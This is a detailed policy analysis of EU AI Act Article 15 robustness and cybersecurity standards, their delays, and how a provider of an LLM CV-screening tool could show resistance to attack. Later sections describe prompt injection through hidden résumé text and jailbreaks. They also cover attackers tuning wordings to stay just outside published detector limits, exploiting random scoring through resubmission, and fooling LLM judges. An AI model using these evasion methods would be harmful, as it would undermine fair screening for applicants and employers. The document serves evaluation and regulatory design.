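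### Tests and acceptance criteria

Clause 11 has separate sub-clauses on testing for poisoning, adversarial attacks, confidentiality attacks and exploitation of the model or algorithm. Another covers "composite and red-team testing", in which testers act as attackers and can combine methods. A sub-clause on "life cycle triggers" presumably specifies when the provider has to repeat the tests, for instance after retraining.

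The part on adversarial testing covers the choice of attacks, the design of the tests and, in clause 11.5.4, assumptions about what the attacker knows. These assumptions can decide the result. If prEN 18282 let providers assume an attacker who knows little, a filter that blocks one well-known phrase might pass. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security Testing of AI* (2024), a technical report from another European standards organisation, has a separate category for techniques that require full knowledge of the model, including gradient-based ones. Requiring such tests whenever an attacker could download the model would rule out one of the easiest ways to make a weak system look secure. The clause's title does not show which approach the draft takes.

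A limit on attack success rates would most naturally appear in clause 11.9, "Acceptance criteria". But this clause is very short. In DIN's edition it begins on page 40, which must also fit the whole sub-clause on red-team testing and at least two others on documentation. That leaves no room for a table of limits by type of system and attack. More likely, the clause requires providers to set their own criteria, perhaps with some rules on how to do so.

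### Objective criteria and justified alternatives

The introduction lists four principles for interpreting the draft. Under the fourth, eliminating all cybersecurity risks is impossible, and the measures do not guarantee protection against every attack. This agrees with Nolte and colleagues' reading of Article 15. Given the state of research, promising more in a standard would be misleading.

The third principle lets providers use alternative measures when a technique is not "reasonably attainable", as long as they can justify those measures in their technical documentation. This is sensible in many cases. For example, a seller that can only send queries to a laboratory's model cannot scan its parameters for backdoors, but it can compare the model's rankings with those of another company's model. Without this rule, the standard would have to either exclude such sellers or leave out scanning.

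The public text does not explain what makes a technique unattainable. The word could mean that the technique does not exist yet, that it does not suit the product, or that the provider finds it too expensive. Adversarial training multiplies the cost of training, so a provider that wants to save money could call it unattainable and document monitoring instead.

According to the scope, there will be "objective criteria" for deciding whether a solution adequately achieves a given goal. This is compatible with the third principle if the criteria apply to the goal and the freedom applies to the means. Building rules, for example, can let an architect replace steel with timber as long as the beam carries the required load. But the required load is a number, and an engineer can test the beam against it. Suppose the goal for the CV tool were that an expert with 40 hours to prepare could change the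 ranking in no more than 1% of attempts. The seller could then use any defence that achieved this. If the goal were only an "appropriate" level of resistance, the seller would be justifying its measures by its own idea of what is appropriate.

A criterion can be objective without setting a limit on the success rate. For example, an auditor can check whether the testers knew how a filter worked and whether they tried to get around it. This kind of criterion would be consistent with the JRC's brief, which says that standards cannot prescribe security measures for every system but should define security objectives and how to verify them through testing. The objectives should apply mainly to the whole system, because measures inside a model cannot be relied on to work perfectly.

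Clause 9.3 of prEN 18282 links "risk acceptance" to the system's general risk controls, so the other draft, prEN 18228, seems to govern how much risk may remain. But CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the public sample of prEN 18228, states that providers must set objective criteria for acceptable risk and that the document "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Unless the unpublished clauses set such levels, the seller of the CV tool could follow both standards fully and be bound only by limits it chose itself.

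The risk management draft also defines the "generally acknowledged state of the art" as what people currently accept as good practice. This does not necessarily include experimental research. A provider would therefore not have to adopt a new design such as CaMeL, which separates planning from reading, until it became normal practice.

### Does the draft cover jailbreaks?

The draft defines an adversarial example as a typical or expected input with a "small perturbation" that makes the system behave very differently and in an unwanted way. Article 15(5) covers inputs designed to cause the model to make a mistake, whatever the size of the perturbation.

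The definition gives no way of measuring changes to text, so it is unclear whether the recruiter makes a small perturbation when she gets the CV tool to sort candidates by age by claiming it is a training exercise. If she leads up to the request over ten messages, the change is clearly not small, although the result is the same. Even some attacks on images are doubtful cases. A sticker on a road sign covers only a small area, but it changes the pixels there drastically.

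Other definitions in the draft fill much of this gap. "Model evasion" means altering a system's correct behaviour on specific inputs, with no limit on the size of the change. The recruiter's jailbreak fits this definition because refusing to sort people by age is correct behaviour. It also fits the definition of direct prompt injection, in which an attacker gives the system instructions to influence its behaviour "contrary to its intended use". A separate definition of indirect prompt injection covers the candidate who hides instructions in a CV. The draft is clearer than the Act here, since Article 15 does not mention prompt injection.

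The draft is less clear about whether the recruiter counts as an attacker. Its definition of an attack includes attempts to make unauthorised use of an asset, which suggests she does. But like the Act, it calls the third parties "unauthorized" in one place and "malicious" in another. The risk management draft covers her either way, because it notes that foreseeable misuse can be intentional.

It is harder to tell what providers have to do about these attacks. Clause 10.6 deals with threats to generative models, including large language models, but it takes up less than a page in DIN's edition and has no sub-clauses for the five steps. The clause on data poisoning may help providers more, because the draft's definition of poisoning includes tampering with data that a system retrieves while in use. An instruction planted in the CV tool's reference database could therefore count as both poisoning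 and prompt injection.

The titles of the sub-clauses on testing do not mention prompt injection either. It may come under red-team testing or adversarial testing. If it comes under adversarial testing, the problem of size would return, because a note in the draft says that adversarial attacks rely on adversarial examples. A provider could conclude that it only has to test slightly altered inputs. The committee could avoid this by replacing its definition of adversarial examples with the wording of Article 15(5).

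### Robustness gets a separate part

A different standard, prEN 18229, covers the accidental errors and faults addressed in Article 15(4). Called the "AI trustworthiness framework", it also covers logging, transparency, human oversight and accuracy. The European committee declined to develop the framework jointly with the international organisations ISO and IEC. ETUC's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024), a trade-union publication, attributes this decision to the special features of the European context.

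The committee first planned to cover accuracy and robustness together in Part 2. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, an entry in the institute's project register, says that this part would have "high-level horizontal requirements" and a method for adapting them to particular fields or applications. Horizontal requirements apply to all kinds of AI systems in every sector. Part 2 now covers transparency, and Part 5 covers robustness. DIN lists Part 5 as a project begun in August 2026. The register gives Part 5's title but no summary, and no draft is public.

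The new part on accuracy may indicate what Part 5 will look like. *AI trustworthiness framework*, published by StandICT.eu, an EU initiative that supports standards experts, describes the accuracy part as requirements and guidance that are not specific to any sector. The description no longer mentions the method for adapting requirements. If the committee has dropped that method and does the same for robustness, the makers of a tumour detector and a CV tool will get much the same instructions. But the description is only two sentences long, so the accuracy part may still include the method.

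### Testing neural networks under ISO/IEC 24029

The international series ISO/IEC 24029 is more concrete, though it covers only neural networks. Part 1, which European standards bodies adopted in 2023, gives an overview of existing methods. It is a technical report that provides background, so it could not create a presumption of conformity, although Tamponi and colleagues call it a harmonised standard in one passage. Part 2 covers formal methods, which prove that a network has some property, much as the certificates described earlier do for image classifiers.

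Part 3 covers statistical methods and was still a draft in December 2025. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), which is public in full, requires an organisation to define where the system will be used and document the risks to its robustness. The organisation then chooses a threshold and tests the system with and without each disturbance, as well as with meaningful combinations of disturbances.

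For example, suppose a diagnostic model is right on 94% of ordinary scans and 88% of scans from a new machine, a drop of six percentage points. If the hospital's supplier has set a threshold of eight points, the model "shall be considered robust" in this respect under the draft, but it would fail if the threshold were five.

The supplier has to choose the threshold before the test and justify it by the task, the circumstances of use and existing good practice, so it cannot move the threshold after a bad result. But a supplier that sets no threshold at the start of the project may set one during development in light of the model's baseline performance. It can then pick a threshold that it already expects the model to meet.

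The draft's sub-clause on measuring adversarial robustness has only two sentences. Under them, an organisation can count how often the network misclassifies inputs when an attacker may change them by up to a fixed amount, and it can use standard attacks such as projected gradient descent. Neither sentence obliges anyone to run the test, because standards use "shall" for requirements and "can" only for possibilities. Elsewhere the draft lists adversarial testing as one example of how to measure a drop in performance. It also describes a method for estimating a lower limit on the change needed to alter a network's decision, but recommends it only for comparing models. None of these passages mentions adaptive attacks. A network that rounds its inputs, as in the earlier example, could score very well against a standard attack and still be easy to fool. A competent tester would therefore learn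 little new about deliberate attacks from Part 3.

European standards can refer to international ones or adopt them in full, so Part 5 of prEN 18229 or the cybersecurity standard could use these methods. The methods would contribute to a presumption of conformity only if the Commission cited the European standard.

### Robustness of what, and to what?

ISO/IEC describes robustness as the ability to maintain performance "under any circumstances". Tamponi and colleagues argue that such a definition is too abstract to test. In their terms, a robustness claim has to specify robustness "of what" (the aspect of performance) and "to what" (the changes).

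The first choice depends on which mistakes matter most. A filter that selects safe videos for children should let almost nothing harmful through, even if it rejects many harmless videos. A shop that wants to catch thieves may accept some false alarms. If bad lighting makes both systems raise more false alarms, this is a problem for the shop but does not make the children less safe. Measuring only overall accuracy would not distinguish the two cases.

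The second choice depends on the use, the data and the type of model. Tamponi and colleagues illustrate this with two studies of neural networks that detect disease in medical images. In one, researchers tested a network that detects kidney cancer in tissue samples against six kinds of adversarial attack, each at three strengths. In the other, researchers took a network trained to detect signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays from a Chinese hospital and tested it on American X-rays to see whether it worked for a different population.

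This comparison shows how much robustness tests can differ within one field, but it doesn't show that they should differ. Fraud is also possible with chest X-rays, and a network for tissue samples may also be used on samples from unfamiliar patients. The researchers may have just studied the problem that interested them. A provider who followed either example would miss a risk that the other covers, which supports the case for the systematic list that Tamponi and colleagues want.

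They propose standards in several layers:

- General standards would set common principles and terms.
- Standards for each field would list the relevant disturbances, their causes and ways to reduce their effects.
- A public repository, maintained by the standards organisations, would collect current tests, benchmarks and experience from providers.
- Regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test systems under an authority's supervision, would show whether a system works in realistic conditions.

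They base this proposal partly on the Commission's request to CEN and CENELEC, which calls for concrete, verifiable specifications, including test procedures, and allows special provisions for particular uses. Where a standard can't cover every purpose, it should at least offer a range of technical options and explain how to apply them. In November 2025, Tamponi and colleagues doubted that the planned general standards would do this. The December 2025 ISO/IEC draft partly addresses this concern, because it requires organisations to specify the disturbances and the expected behaviour. But it doesn't list disturbances for each field, so it won't alert providers to ones they haven't considered.

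Separate standards for each field would take a lot of experts' time, and the existing projects are already late. Entries that providers later added to the repository could not give rise to a presumption of conformity, because the Commission would not have reviewed them before citing the standard. Tamponi and colleagues accept that these entries would only be informative. The most up-to-date material would therefore give providers the least legal protection, though it could still help an authority judge whether a method was out of date.

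### Process standards and numerical thresholds

The public drafts are process standards, which specify what a provider must examine, test and record. They do not set thresholds for the system's results, such as a maximum attack success rate. This largely follows the recommendation of the JRC, which wants a small number of horizontal standards with clear criteria, and more specific ones where necessary.

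Research on attacks supports this approach. The most robust CIFAR-10 classifier correctly classifies about 74% of attacked images. A 90% threshold would exclude every model on that leaderboard, while a 70% threshold would admit a model that misclassifies more than a quarter of attacked images. Neither threshold would be very informative about a product in which a doctor also checks each image. For language models, a threshold would require a fixed set of attacks or a fixed amount of work by testers, and a product that passes against this year's attacks may fail against next year's. A duty to test against current attacks stays useful longer than a fixed threshold, especially if committees take years to revise a standard.

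The risk management draft borrows from EN ISO 14971, the corresponding standard for medical devices, which also lets manufacturers set the acceptable level of risk. But manufacturers and regulators have decades of experience with how an infusion pump can fail. Providers have a much shorter record of prompt injection to draw on, and unlike mechanical faults, attackers change their methods to get around safeguards.

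The main argument for thresholds is that, without them, a process standard can give weak and robust systems the same presumption of conformity. Suppose the seller of the CV tool completes every step of the standard, finds that hidden instructions change the ranking in 30% of tests, and declares this acceptable under its own criteria. The seller may still benefit from the presumption, and an authority that objects has to prove its case without a figure in the standard to rely on. A more careful competitor that spends another six months getting the rate down to 2% receives the same legal protection. Thresholds would remove the competitor's disadvantage. They would also make it clear to a small company when it has done enough, which matters if it can't afford lawyers to argue about the word "appropriate".

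The procedure for assessing draft standards gives this argument some support. Tamponi and colleagues refer to a checklist that requires the mandatory parts of a standard to leave no room for arbitrary choices. A limit that a provider can set freely would hardly meet this condition. The ISO/IEC draft comes closer because it requires the provider to justify its threshold, but two providers could still justify very different ones.

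A standard could also specify the test and let the provider decide what attack success rate is acceptable. It could require testers who know the defences, set a minimum testing time, and have the provider report the success rate in the instructions for use, where Article 13 already requires information on cybersecurity. Employers could then compare two CV tools, and an authority could ask why one seller accepts a rate 15 times as high as another's. In narrower fields where experts agree on what to measure, such as face recognition at border gates, the committee could add a maximum rate. If a standard specified neither the test nor a maximum rate, a low reported rate would be weak evidence of robustness, because the provider might have used inexperienced testers and given them only a few hours.

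## Why the standards are late and what applies without them

CEN and CENELEC have not yet published a standard that could give a provider the presumption of conformity with Article 15. They have missed two deadlines, and the EU postponed Article 15 in 2026 partly because of these delays.

### Missed deadlines

The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, 14 months before the final Act appeared in the Official Journal, and set a deadline of 30 April 2025. In June 2025 it updated the request to fit the adopted Act and extended the deadline to August 2025. According to the European Parliament's guide, CEN and CENELEC missed both dates. In April 2025, ETUC warned of delays but still expected the drafts to go out for public comment one after another over the summer. The first draft, on quality management, did not go out until the autumn.

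In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft standards. The European Commission later reported that the main issues were how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and what each one covered.

Work on the cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, began on 5 November 2024, according to DIN. A year later the working group showed its draft to the Commission, which concluded that it needed improvements before it could create a presumption of conformity. That December, ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported that the drafters had since started "a comprehensive redrafting exercise". The new version reached the enquiry stage in May 2026. The table compares planned dates with what happened. Its dates for the cybersecurity draft come from a catalogue entry for CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*.

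| Step | Planned date | Outcome or latest plan |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery of all requested standards | 30 April 2025, then August 2025 | One published by October 2026 |
| Enquiry on cybersecurity | 27 August 2025 | Began on 7 May 2026 |
| Enquiry on accuracy and robustness | 11 February 2026 | Two new projects begun on 4 August 2026 |
| Publication of the cybersecurity standard | End of 2026 | 12 January 2027 |
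| Article 15 applies to Annex III systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 15 applies to Annex I systems | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

If CEN and CENELEC meet the January date, the Commission will have almost eleven months to assess and cite the cybersecurity standard before Article 15 takes effect for the CV tool. The Commission has also promised to check every requested standard before the enquiry, which should shorten the final assessment.

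The robustness standard is much less likely to be ready. The cybersecurity project is scheduled to take 26 months from start to publication. At the same pace, the robustness project, which DIN lists as starting in August 2026, would produce a standard in October 2028, after Article 15 has taken effect for all high-risk systems. The project may go faster because the committee can reuse material from its earlier draft on accuracy and robustness.

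### The shortcuts of October 2025

In mid-October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to get the standards out by the end of 2026. Two weeks earlier they had stopped registering new AI projects that had nothing to do with the Commission's request. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes two main changes:

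- A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups, which normally write the drafts, would then see them for information and final comments.
- If the national standards bodies approved a draft at the enquiry stage, CEN and CENELEC could publish it without the usual second vote, called the formal vote.

Several committee members objected. Critics argued that a smaller drafting group and fewer steps would weaken consensus, according to *Speed vs Safety* (2025), a note by the law firm CMS. Some drafters expected serious harm to standardisation. MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters say* (2025) also reports opposition from several of the key people involved. CEN and CENELEC answered that anyone could still comment during the enquiry. ETUC reports that the committee's chair took the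 concerns into account when drawing up a plan for applying the measures.

The critics have a point about the formal vote, because if CEN and CENELEC skip it, they intend to deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard. For example, someone might point out that the cybersecurity draft defines adversarial examples too narrowly, as small changes to an input. If the national bodies approve the draft anyway, that definition could remain in the first published version, and companies would design their tests around it. The committee may still correct some mistakes before publication, since its calendar of November 2025 included limited time for resolving comments.

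Still, a small company may find a standard with a few known faults more useful than none. But the measures have not saved as much time as CEN and CENELEC hoped. The cybersecurity standard is planned for slightly after the end of 2026. CMS lists trustworthiness among the subjects of the fast-tracked drafts, so the draft on accuracy and robustness was probably one of the six. The committee has since split that draft into two new projects.

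### Explanations for the delay

One explanation for the delay is the size of the task. About 200 people from 22 European countries registered for the November 2025 meeting of JTC 21, the joint CEN and CENELEC committee that writes the AI standards. For the risk management draft alone, the committee had to work through more than 400 requests to reconsider earlier decisions. It also could not simply adopt existing international standards. The Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001, on AI management systems, as a basis for the Act's quality management rules because the standard's concept of "risk" was fundamentally different from the Act's.

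Such delays are common in European standardisation. The standards blog adamleonsmith gives several examples, including a revision of the European cement standard that has been under way for over a decade. Engineers have long understood cement, so a standard can be very late even when the science is mature.

Commission officials told the committee in November 2025 that the delays were largely due to a shortage of technical expertise. A presentation published by the Council of the EU also includes a request for national standards bodies to support newly appointed experts. A shortage is a plausible explanation because few people know both how to attack a machine-learning model and how to write a European standard, although the Commission set the deadlines and might prefer not to call them unrealistic.

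Disputes over fundamental rights probably held up some drafts more than others. According to CMS, consensus was particularly difficult on trustworthiness, data sets and bias. For example, experts who disagree about which differences between male and female applicants' results are unfair will also disagree about how to measure bias in a hiring tool. The cybersecurity draft raises fewer questions of this kind.

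The committee may have been late because no known defence reliably stops a determined attacker, which left it with nothing reliable to standardise. There is some evidence for this. The adamleonsmith blog lists, among the causes of the delay, that the EU wants standards in areas "where there is no existing state of the art", although it doesn't mention cybersecurity specifically. The cybersecurity draft says that techniques "cannot be equally mature or available" for every type of system. If the experts did not know what to require, that could also explain the lack of detail the Commission criticised, but overwork could explain it too.

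Immature science seems to be a minor cause of the delay, because standards that do not depend on unsolved problems in machine learning are also late. The quality management standard missed the extended deadline by about a year, and Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's website on standards and quality, still lists the logging standard as under development. Whatever delayed those standards probably delayed the cybersecurity standard as well. The state of the science may better explain why the public part of the cybersecurity draft sets no limit on successful attacks.

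Outsiders can't easily check any of these explanations, because the committee does not publish its minutes or its experts' affiliations. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in the EU, complained about this to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions. The group also claimed that a few large companies dominate the work. The Commission replied in February 2026 that, according to a survey by the committee, more than half of the experts were independent or came from civil society, public authorities or universities. It also argued that standards become part of EU law only once it cites them, so the public has no overriding interest in seeing drafts and minutes before then. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, welcomed the reply in an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness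 and accountability*, but asked for a meeting to discuss transparency further.

### The postponement of 2026

The 2026 amendment to the AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, entered into force on 27 July, six days before Article 15 would have begun to apply to the CV tool. It postponed the rules for Annex III systems by 16 months and those for Annex I systems by a year.

In November 2025, the Commission had proposed that the rules begin to apply once standards and other support were available, and at the latest on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The adopted regulation drops the link to standards and keeps only these two dates, though a recital calls on the Commission to have standards, guidance or other support in place in good time. The seller of the CV tool therefore knows when it has to comply, whether or not the robustness standard is finished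 by then.

According to the recitals, the lack of standards and delays in setting up national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected. Keeping the original date would have raised costs further. A small company would have had to work out for itself what "appropriate" resistance to attack means, and perhaps redo its tests when the standard appeared. National authorities might also have interpreted the same wording differently.

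There is also a good case against the postponement. Standards are voluntary, so a company can comply with Article 15 without one, though at greater cost. Job applicants have to wait another 16 months for legal protection against a tool that is easy to manipulate. Extending the deadline because standards are late takes some pressure off the people who write them. According to the regulation, the postponement does not reduce the level of protection. That is true of the wording of Article 15, but the people these systems assess in the meantime have less protection.

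The delay also leaves more systems exempt for longer. Under Article 111, most high-risk systems already on the market when the rules take effect have to comply only if their design changes significantly after that date. One unit lawfully sold before that date exempts later units of the same type and model. If the seller launches its CV tool in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design to private employers without complying with Article 15. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

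This exemption could discourage security improvements. Suppose the seller rebuilds the tool so that the model reading CVs cannot control anything else. That might count as a significant design change and bring the tool under the Act, but adding another filter probably would not. A seller who wants to avoid the Act therefore has a reason to add the filter, even if the redesign would be more secure.

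The amendment did not change the text of Articles 15 and 41, but it changed how Article 15 applies to some products. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to identify cases in which a product law already protects people at least as well as parts of the AI Act, and it can limit the overlapping requirements, including those in Article 15. Article 15 no longer applies directly to AI in machinery. Instead, the Commission must add corresponding requirements to the EU's machinery law, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

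An addition to Article 40 requires the Commission to request standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and the product laws together. This could spare manufacturers duplicate tests and paperwork, but it adds work for standards bodies that are already behind schedule.

### What a provider can use instead

Without a cited standard, a provider has to show in its technical documentation that its system complies with Article 15, perhaps with the draft cybersecurity standard as a guide. The Act offers other ways to obtain a presumption of conformity, at least for cybersecurity.

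Under Article 41, the Commission can write "common specifications", technical rules that create the same presumption as a cited standard. It may do this if, for example, the standards bodies have missed their deadline and it does not expect to cite a suitable standard within a reasonable period. Common specifications are harder to ignore than a voluntary standard because a provider that departs from them must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent.

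CEN and CENELEC have missed their deadline. The Commission could probably make a stronger case for common specifications on robustness than on cybersecurity, where a standard is due in January. But it told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that it had no plans to write any common specifications. It said it would reconsider if the finished standards were inadequate, and that it might issue guidance in the meantime. Its reluctance is understandable, because it would need the same scarce expertise as the committee and would have to repeal its specifications once it cited a standard on the same subject. But if it waits for the robustness standard before deciding, common specifications may also come too late.

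An EU cybersecurity certificate under Article 42(2) creates a presumption of conformity only for the requirements it covers, and only if the Official Journal has published a reference to the scheme. If the CV tool had a certificate for its encryption and password protection, the seller could rely on it for ordinary hacking but would still have to show how the tool handles instructions hidden in a CV.

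The route through the Cyber Resilience Act, now repeated in Article 42(3), has two conditions. The manufacturer must meet that law's security requirements for the product and for handling vulnerabilities. Its declaration of conformity must also demonstrate that the product achieves the level of cybersecurity that Article 15 requires. To meet this second condition, the manufacturer still has to decide what level is appropriate and how to prove that the product reaches it.

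The route does not cover every product either. The Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices, so the provider of a diagnostic model that counts as a medical device can't use the route. The CV tool may also fall outside that law if it runs only as an online service, but a version that employers install on their own computers would normally be covered. Under the text adopted in 2024, most of the Cyber Resilience Act applies from 11 December 2027, nine days after Article 15 takes effect for the CV tool.

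Official guidance can also help with robustness. The amended Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15. AESIA, Spain's supervisory agency for AI, has published practical guides to the high-risk requirements, including robustness and cybersecurity. They are useful evidence of what AESIA expects, but they create no presumption of conformity, and an authority in another country may expect something else. JTC 21 is also writing an overview of the planned standards to help companies prepare.

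### When a missing standard requires an outside assessor

Article 43 requires a provider to carry out a conformity assessment before selling a high-risk system. For most Annex III systems, including the CV tool, the provider does this itself, whether or not a standard exists. It checks its quality management and technical documentation against the Act, and no outside body has to approve the result.

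The rules differ for biometric systems, which in Annex III are systems that identify people remotely, sort them by sensitive characteristics or recognise their emotions. Their providers may choose self-assessment only if they have applied harmonised standards or common specifications. Otherwise they need a notified body, an independent assessor that a member state has designated. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, a supervisory authority acts as the notified body.

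Suppose that in December 2027 a cybersecurity standard exists but a robustness standard does not, and a company wants to sell a system that recognises shoplifters from their faces. Because the standards would cover only some of the requirements, the company would probably need a notified body to assess the system, even if it had followed every standard available. It would have to pay for the assessment and might have to wait for it. The amendment lists delays in setting up the national system for designating assessors among the reasons for the postponement, so there may be few to choose from.

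A similar rule applies to some products under Annex I. Certain product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it follows harmonised standards. Under the amended Article 43, the manufacturer of a product containing a high-risk AI system keeps this option only if it has also applied standards or common specifications for *all* the requirements in Articles 8 to 15.

Makers of radio equipment have had this problem before. According to adamleonsmith, nearly all of them had to plan for expensive outside assessments until 2025 because there were no harmonised standards for certain cybersecurity duties.

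A notified body assessing a biometric system has less reason than the seller to accept a weak test, and it can demand further evidence. But it also has no standard to follow, so it must judge how much resistance to attack is appropriate. Two notified bodies could therefore reach different conclusions about the same face-recognition system. The seller of the CV tool has no standard to follow either, and it can approve its own product.

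## How an appropriate level could be shown, and whether the duty can be met

Even a provider that approves its own product must document why the product's resistance to attack is "appropriate". In the CV tool, a language model scores the text of each application, and recruiters see a ranked list. Some applications contain text that recruiters can't see, and the seller wants to show that this text rarely changes the ranking.

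### Benchmarks under Article 15(2)

Article 15(2) requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy, robustness and other aspects of performance. It does not name cybersecurity, although the Act puts deliberate attacks under that heading. In November 2025 Tamponi and colleagues wrote that such benchmarks were still lacking. If no recognised benchmark exists, the checklist for recruitment tools by Punzi and colleagues requires the provider to justify its own choice, for instance by comparing it with the academic literature.

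Researchers have built benchmarks for small images and for agents, but neither kind covers hiring. The closest thing to a test set for the CV tool is in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). The paper searched 196,682 real CVs from the recruitment-software company hireEZ and found hidden text meant to influence screening in about 1% of them. More than 90% of the CVs with hidden text contained no instruction, only material such as a list of skills in white letters, which the paper also counts as prompt injection. Applicants were already hiding such text in 2019, before language models were common in screening, probably to fool keyword searches.

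General-purpose detectors of prompt injection did badly in a test with 10,000 CVs, 100 of them manipulated. Two detectors found only five and seven of the 100, because their developers had built them to look for explicit instructions. A third found 87 but flagged more than 9,000 CVs in total. A seller could therefore do well on a general benchmark and still miss most of the manipulations applicants try.

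The test results also depend on which applicants are used. In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) added self-promotional text to résumés without adding any qualifications. The text reliably improved an applicant's rank when the applicants were similarly qualified and few of them used it. When their qualifications differed more, the text helped less on average, but it sometimes lifted a weaker applicant above a stronger one. A seller who tests a system only on applicants with very different qualifications will probably underestimate the problem.

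### What 600 failed attacks prove

Suppose testers pick 600 real applications at random and add to each a manipulation picked at random from a large collection. An attack succeeds if it moves the applicant onto the shortlist, and none of the 600 does. The true success rate may still be above zero. If it is p, the chance of seeing no success in n independent attempts is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that is still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one for which this chance equals 5%:

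$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. For 600 attempts it gives 3/600, so the seller can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 0.5%.

Even at a success rate of 0.5% per attempt, an attack is likely to succeed eventually against a popular tool, because the tool faces many attempts. If it processes 100,000 applications a year and 1% contain hidden text, it faces 1,000 attempts a year. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.995^1000, or about 99%. To show that the chance of any success in 1,000 attempts is at most 5%, testers would need to run about 58,000 attempts without a success.

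How much a single successful attack matters depends on the product. One jailbreak may be too many if it produces usable instructions for a nerve agent. For the CV tool, the expected number of successes is more informative. At 0.5%, it is five a year among 100,000 applications, and the tool's ordinary mistakes may well do more harm than those five.

The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. If the testers used only 20 wordings and inserted each into 30 CVs, a wording that fails once may fail every time. If the choice of CV never affects the result, the test is equivalent to only 20 attempts, and the upper limit rises from 0.5% to about 14%.

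Zhang and colleagues' study shows that finding no manipulation in a small sample proves little. Two detectors both classified 61,151 CVs as harmless. Reviewers checked 100 of these by hand and found no hidden manipulation, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign that the detectors rarely miss any. By the rule of three, however, up to 3% of the 61,151 could still be manipulated, or about 1,800 CVs. That is more than twice the roughly 720 manipulated CVs that the detectors found. Zhang and colleagues therefore call their figure of 1% a lower bound.

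### Attackers who do not sample at random

The 0.5% limit applies to attacks drawn from the testers' collection, but a determined applicant tries different wordings until one works, then uses that one. A collection of 10,000 wordings could include 20 that work on almost every CV. The average success rate would be 0.2%, and there would be about a 30% chance that a random sample of 600 contained none of the 20. An applicant who found one would succeed almost every time, and so would anyone he shared it with.

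Zhang and colleagues' cheaper detector could be open to the same kind of search. It flags, for example, text that is smaller than 4 points or too close in colour to the background. They have published these limits, so an applicant can try to stay just outside them. They assume that applicants don't know how the screening works, which is realistic for most people but not for a company that sells CV advice.

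Random variation in the tool's answers can help a persistent attacker too. If the same CV scores 70 on one day and 78 on another, an applicant who can submit it repeatedly needs only one lucky result. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) found that randomness in a defence can directly increase its vulnerability to repeated attempts, and that the randomness is often unnecessary. The seller could score each file once and store the result.

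### Why evaluation has become harder

Testing against adaptive attackers was already difficult for image classifiers. According to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), researchers quickly showed that most proposed defences had been tested incorrectly or incompletely. In *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025), Rando, Zhang and colleagues, of Anthropic and ETH Zurich, argue that language models have made the situation worse.

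Rando and colleagues name the search for attacks as a problem, along with the lack of limits on what an attacker may write and the difficulty of defining harm. Gradients are less useful for finding attacks on text, because text consists of separate words and can't change by tiny amounts. They report that people still find stronger attacks than automated methods do, so a developer can't rely on a program to find the worst case. That comparison may be out of date, since the UK AI Security Institute reported a fully automated attack on Anthropic's classifiers in 2026.

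Because harm is hard to define, researchers often use another language model to judge whether an attack succeeded. Rando and colleagues point out that some judges count any answer other than a refusal as a success, and that attackers can manipulate the judge itself. If a defence uses a filter that resembles the judge, both may miss the same attacks, giving the defence a nearly perfect score.

The judge's errors can easily outweigh the effect the seller wants to measure. If the judge misses one success in five, 600 attempts with no reported successes support an upper limit of about 0.62% on the success rate instead of 0.5%, provided the misses are random. If it wrongly reports a success in 1% of failed attacks, it produces six false alarms in 600 attempts, whereas a true rate of 0.5% would produce only three successes. A person can check the six reports in an hour. Finding the missed successes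 takes much longer, because someone has to reread the attacks the judge marked as failures.

Real judges can be much worse than that. In Zhang and colleagues' study, a detector based on a model that reads images and text flagged 85 CVs that the other detector had passed. Reviewers confirmed only 41. In many of the other cases, the model had reported plainly visible text as hidden.

Rando and colleagues acknowledge that prompt injection often has a clear goal, which makes success easier to measure. The seller of the CV tool doesn't need a judge for its main test, because it can compare an applicant's rank with and without the added text. It should first score the unaltered CV several times to see how much the rank varies between runs.

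Updates to the model are harder to deal with. Companies often change the models they offer online without announcing it, and Rando and colleagues say that this makes it unclear which version a researcher has tested. The seller can't use 600 clean attempts on the March version to prove anything about the April version. Punzi and colleagues ask providers whether changes in another company's model could cause errors, and suggest version control and alerts for unusual results as evidence. They also say that a new version of the underlying model might count as a "substantial modification" and require a new conformity assessment. The seller could ask the laboratory for a fixed version and repeat the test after each update, using both new and old attacks.

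### Measuring the attacker's effort

The seller could measure how much work a successful attack takes instead of a success rate, as the UK AI Security Institute and FAR.AI do for jailbreaks. It might hire three experts who know the tool's filters and give each 40 hours and a trial account. The experts would record how long they take to find a wording that puts a weaker applicant on the shortlist, and whether the same wording works for other vacancies.

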